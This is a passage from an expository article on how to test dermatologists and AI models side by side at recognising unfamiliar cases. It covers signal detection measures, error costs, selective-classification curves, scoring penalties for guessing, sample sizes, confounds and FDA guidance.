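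5. Start with a long run in which perhaps 2% of the cases are unfamiliar, then use a run with about 20%. Don't tell participants either share. The order matters because experts who have just met several strange cases will start looking for more.
6. Score the diagnoses and the flags separately.

The researchers have to label each case as familiar or unfamiliar separately for each participant.

| | Dermatologist has seen it | New to the dermatologist |
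|---|---|---|
| In the model's training data | Common mole | Tropical infection |
| Not in the training data | Scar | Newly described disease |

A dermatologist who knows scars raises a false alarm if she flags one as unfamiliar, but a model trained without images of scars should flag the same picture. Cases that are new to both give the fairest comparison, but they are rare, so researchers may have to invent some, such as a realistic picture of a rash that doesn't exist. Both the expert and the model should flag such a picture, whatever diagnosis they add.

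### Comparing two readers

Suppose two readers each judge 200 cases that are familiar to them and 50 that aren't. Either reader could be a dermatologist or a model.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar cases flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Familiar cases flagged | 60 of 200 (30%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| Share of flags that are right if 2% of cases are unfamiliar | 5% | 17% |

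Reader A catches more of the unfamiliar cases, but she also flags far more of everything. The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") separates how well a reader can tell the two kinds of case apart from how readily she flags. It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each case seems more or less strange to the reader and that she flags every case above some threshold. The strangeness of familiar cases follows a bell curve. The strangeness of unfamiliar cases follows a curve of the same width, centred higher up. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is

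d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z is the probit function, which turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0. For A, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so d′ is about 1.37. B's hit rate of 50% contributes nothing, and z(0.05) is −1.64, so her d′ is 1.64.

On these figures, B is better than A at any threshold. If B raised false alarms on 30% of familiar cases, as A does, she should catch about 87% of the unfamiliar ones, against A's 80%. If A cut her false alarms to B's 5%, she should catch about 39%, against B's 50%.

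With only 50 unfamiliar cases, however, B's lead could be luck. If the two readers' errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in d′ runs from about −0.35 to 0.91. The test clearly shows that A flags cases more readily than B, but not that B is better at telling them apart.

Suppose 2% of the clinic's patients, or 20 in every 1,000, have an unfamiliar condition. A would flag 16 of those 20 and 294 of the other 980, so about 5% of her flags would be right. B would flag 10 of the 20 and 49 of the 980, so about 17% of hers would be right. In the test, A's flags were right 40% of the time and B's 71%, because unfamiliar cases were ten times as common there.

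A perfect hit rate makes d′ impossible to compute, because z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of cases. The d′ of a reader who catches everything then depends partly on how many cases there were. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can tell words they produced from words they were given. In one experiment, every model identified all of its own words, so the differences in d′ came only from false alarms. If everyone catches every unfamiliar case, the test needs unfamiliar cases that are harder to spot.

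The assumption of equal widths may also be wrong. Some unfamiliar diseases look bizarre and others look like flu, so their curve is probably wider. If so, d′ changes when a reader moves her threshold. The researchers can use the ratings from 1 to 6 to calculate an AUROC without assuming any particular curve.

### Confidence in the answer

The researchers should score stated confidence separately from accuracy. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a task from the ability to monitor that accuracy. A diagnostician who is often wrong may still know which of her diagnoses are doubtful. Psychologists often measure this ability with meta-d′, which is calculated from confidence ratings on right and wrong answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that meta-d′ works only for tasks with two possible answers. For a longer list of diagnoses, the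 researchers can report the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

None of these confidence scores measures recognition, because a dermatologist can rightly doubt her diagnosis of a common disease.

### What each kind of error costs

Whether the clinic should prefer A or B depends on what their errors cost. Let a needless referral cost 1 unit and let a missed exception, meaning an unfamiliar case that the reader doesn't flag, cost M units. For every 1,000 patients, A makes 294 needless referrals and misses 4 exceptions, while B makes 49 and misses 10. Their costs are

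A: 294 + 4M

B: 49 + 10M.

A is cheaper only if M is above about 41. At M = 20, A costs 374 units and B costs 249.

The mix of cases matters a great deal. In the test, A made 60 needless referrals and missed 10 exceptions, while B made 10 needless referrals and missed 25 exceptions. If the clinic simply added up the costs in the test, A would look cheaper whenever M was above 3.3. At M = 20, the clinic would choose A and pay 50% more than it needed to.

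Wrong answers on familiar cases also cost something, and referring such a case can prevent one. Suppose both readers misdiagnose 10% of the familiar cases they answer, and each mistake costs 3 units. A answers 686 familiar cases and gets about 69 wrong, while B answers 931 and gets about 93 wrong. Adding these costs lowers the point at which A becomes cheaper from 41 to about 29. (This assumes that the specialist who receives the referral gets the diagnosis right, and that an unfamiliar case always goes wrong if nobody flags it. If readers sometimes diagnose unfamiliar cases correctly, M should be lower.)

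The penalties also determine where a reader should set her threshold. If we ignore the wrong answers, she should flag a case when its chance of being unfamiliar is above 1/(1 + M), which is about 5% when M is 20. The odds that a case is unfamiliar are 1 to 49 before she looks at the patient, so she should flag it only if what she sees multiplies those odds by at least 49/20, or about 2.5. Under the bell-curve model, A would then flag 9% of familiar cases and 51% of unfamiliar ones, and her penalty would fall from 374 units to 284. B is already close to her best threshold and would reduce her penalty by only about 9 units. A clinic that employs A might therefore gain more from telling her how rare unfamiliar cases are than from training her to recognise them.

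### Error rate against the share of cases answered

A single threshold shows only one trade-off between answering and referring. To see the others, researchers can plot the error rate on answered cases against coverage, the share of cases answered. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes building this curve by sorting the cases by confidence, highest first, then calculating the error rate for the first case, the first two, and so on.

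Suppose a reader diagnoses ten cases and ranks them from most to least confident, and her third, seventh, ninth and tenth diagnoses are wrong. If she answers only the first six cases, her error rate is 1 in 6, or 17%. If she answers all ten, it is 40%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, plots error rate against coverage, the share of cases answered. It compares this curve with the flat line expected from declining cases at random. For this reader, that line is at 40%, well above her 17% error rate on the first six cases, so her confidence is useful. The study also reports the highest coverage possible at a chosen error rate. If the clinic accepts at most 20% errors, this reader can answer 60% of cases.

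The left end of the curve is unstable because it is calculated from few cases. In one test by Young and colleagues, a skin classifier's seven most confident predictions out of 100 were right and the eighth was wrong, so its accuracy fell from 100% at 7% coverage to 87.5% at 8%.

This instability affects the usual summary of the curve, the average error rate over all levels of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this average gives too much weight to mistakes made with high confidence. In a set of ten cases ranked from most to least confident, a single mistake adds 0.29 to the average if it ranks first, 0.19 if second and 0.01 if last. Swapping the two most confident cases can therefore change the score by 0.10.

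Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of undetected errors by all the cases, including the declined ones. At 60% coverage, the reader above would score 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 6. Averaged over all levels of coverage, a single mistake adds 0.10 if it ranks first in confidence, 0.09 if it ranks second and 0.01 if it ranks last. On five of the six data sets they tried, switching measures substantially changed the ranking of 13 ways to score confidence. The older error rate, which divides by accepted cases only, is still the right one for telling a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong.

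The curve also depends on the mix of cases. To make the 250 test cases resemble a clinic where 2% are unfamiliar, the researchers can count each unfamiliar case as about 0.08 of a case.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing never lowers the expected score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for admitting ignorance.

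They propose a penalty for wrong answers. If participants should answer only when their confidence is above t, the penalty is t/(1 − t) points. A participant with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 points for t = 0.75, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

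Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One gives no answer to the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Declines when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 64 |
| 1 point (t = 0.5) | 60 | 28 |
| 3 points (t = 0.75) | 60 | −44 |

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold, as some school exams state the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise, one participant may answer more cautiously than another only because they assume different penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training a model with one fixed penalty also fixes how confident it must be to answer. A clinic that needs a different penalty would generally have to retrain the model or choose another.

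Stating the threshold doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

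Larger models may do better. Moon reports that in a later study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models did abstain more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they still scored worse than a model that never answered.

Moon's results suggest two precautions for a joint test. Experts and models should get the same explicit option to refer, because naming the option can change the result so much. The researchers should also repeat some questions at several thresholds to check whether the decisions are consistent. Someone with settled beliefs would not decline a question at a threshold of 0.5 and then answer it at 0.9, but without the added line, one version made inconsistent decisions of this kind on up to 40% of questions.

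*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) instead states only the penalty and leaves the model to work out when to answer. For a penalty of λ points, the best confidence threshold for answering is λ/(1 + λ), so a 3-point penalty gives 0.75. The researchers then use the model's stated confidence to calculate how many points its decisions lose. This is closer to a clinic, where a doctor knows roughly how bad a mistake would be but nobody gives her a threshold.

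### How many cases and readers

The precision of a single model's measured hit rate depends on the number of unfamiliar cases. If the true hit rate is about 50%, the 95% interval is 14 percentage points either way with 50 cases, 7 points with 200 and 5 points with about 400. The false-alarm rate must also be measured precisely, because a small change in it matters when unfamiliar cases are rare. B's 10 false alarms out of 200 are compatible with a true rate between 3% and 9%. The share of her flags that are right would be about 27% at the low end of that range and 10% at the high end, compared with 17% at the observed rate.

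A claim about dermatologists in general also requires testing enough dermatologists. If one dermatologist judges 50 unfamiliar images, all 50 decisions reflect her training and threshold. We would learn more about her from another 50 decisions, but nothing about her colleagues. Similarly, if 20 dermatologists judge one very odd image, their decisions mostly show how odd that image is.

Suppose the average hit rate is 50%, true hit rates vary between dermatologists with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and they vary between images with a standard deviation of 20. With R readers who all judge the same C unfamiliar images, the variance of the average hit rate is

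0.15²/R + 0.20²/C + 0.1875/(R × C),

where 0.1875 is the variance left over for single decisions.

| Readers | Unfamiliar images | Decisions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | ±14 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | ±9 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | ±10 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | ±6 points |

If all 1,000 decisions were independent, the interval would be about ±3 points, so a study that treats them as independent will greatly overstate its precision. Even the ±14 for five readers is too narrow, because five people are too few to estimate how much dermatologists vary.

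The run with few unfamiliar cases needs the most people, because a dermatologist who judges 250 images, 2% of them unfamiliar, sees only five unfamiliar ones. With 30 dermatologists and a pool of 50 unfamiliar images, each used three times, the interval for the average hit rate would be about ±10 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large drop in the hit rate from the run with 20% unfamiliar images, but not to rank individual dermatologists.

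Asking a language model the same question ten times doesn't produce ten cases either. It shows how consistent the model is on that question.

### How the test can mislead

A reader may flag cases because they are hard, not because they are unfamiliar. Suppose she flags 10% of easy familiar cases, 50% of hard familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 180 of the 200 familiar cases are easy, her false-alarm rate is 14% and her d′ is about 1.1, which suggests that she can recognise unfamiliar cases. But her d′ against the hard familiar cases alone is zero. The researchers should therefore report the comparison with hard familiar cases separately, and include more than 20 of them.

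Models can have the same problem when their flags depend on confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence was the best predictor of when GPT-4o abstained, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other factor tested. A model that works this way will decline a familiar question when its confidence is low and answer an unfamiliar one when its confidence is high.

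Picture quality can also reveal which cases are unfamiliar. If images of common diseases come from the clinic's own camera and images of rare ones come from old textbooks, a participant can flag the rare diseases by their faded colours. Researchers can check for this by training a small classifier on only the borders of the images, where there is no lesion. If the classifier can separate familiar from unfamiliar cases, a participant could too, and the researchers need better-matched images.

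A second check is to alter some familiar images slightly and see whether the number of flags rises. Models can be sensitive to such changes. Young and colleagues found that rotating or flipping a picture, or changing its brightness or contrast, changed a classifier's decision about melanoma for 16 lesions in one set of 101.

The choice of cases can leave out the strangest ones. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Man, Machine, or Both?*, point out that reader studies use lesions that somebody has already selected, cropped and confirmed. A test that requires a confirmed diagnosis excludes patients whom nobody managed to diagnose, though they may be the best examples of unfamiliar cases. Researchers could include these patients when scoring flags for unfamiliar cases and leave them out when scoring diagnoses.

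A test also stops working once people know what it contains. Developers can train on published cases, and dermatologists who have taken the test can tell their colleagues to expect something odd. Even a secret test becomes unreliable if developers can submit many versions. Suppose a developer tries 20 detectors, each with a true hit rate of 50%, on the same 50 unfamiliar cases. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 63% by luck. The researchers can limit this by allowing one submission per model and checking any surprisingly good result on a second set of cases kept secret until then.

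### Official guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, covers part of this in its draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft says developers should keep test data away from the people building the model, and that the data should generally come from different sites. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It asks developers to name the data behind any pre-trained model, explain how they chose their thresholds, and justify differences between the training and test data. Developers should also state which version they tested, so that nobody can adjust the model unnoticed after seeing the test data.

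These recommendations match several steps of the joint test, but they are meant to show that a device works for its intended patients. A skin classifier could do well at three new hospitals without anyone learning whether it flags a scar. The recommendations are also non-binding and still in draft. Finalising them is one of FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

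The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August 2026 on medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models. People can type almost anything into such a device, which makes it harder to define the cases it is meant for. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposed approach as "competency-based". According to Hall Render's *FDA seeks input on the future of GenAI enabled medical device oversight* (2026), developers would fix the scope of testing, the scoring rules, the expert judges and the pass mark in advance. They might then have to confirm the results under clinical conditions, for example by running the device alongside doctors who do not use its answers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper contains 26 questions for the public.

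Hall Render reports that FDA is considering master files for the foundation models that many devices build on. A master file lets a company give FDA confidential information that other companies can refer to in their applications. If these files described the training data, FDA could check whether a test case was new to a model, even when outside researchers couldn't.

The FDA has sometimes responded to a gap in testing with a warning. Pham and colleagues describe its 2024 authorisation of the first AI device for detecting skin cancer in primary care. The agency noted that there was little evidence on how many cancers the device finds in people with darker skin, and advised doctors to be cautious. The doctor then has to notice when a patient is outside the tested group, which is easy when the difference is skin colour but much harder when it is a disease she has never seen.
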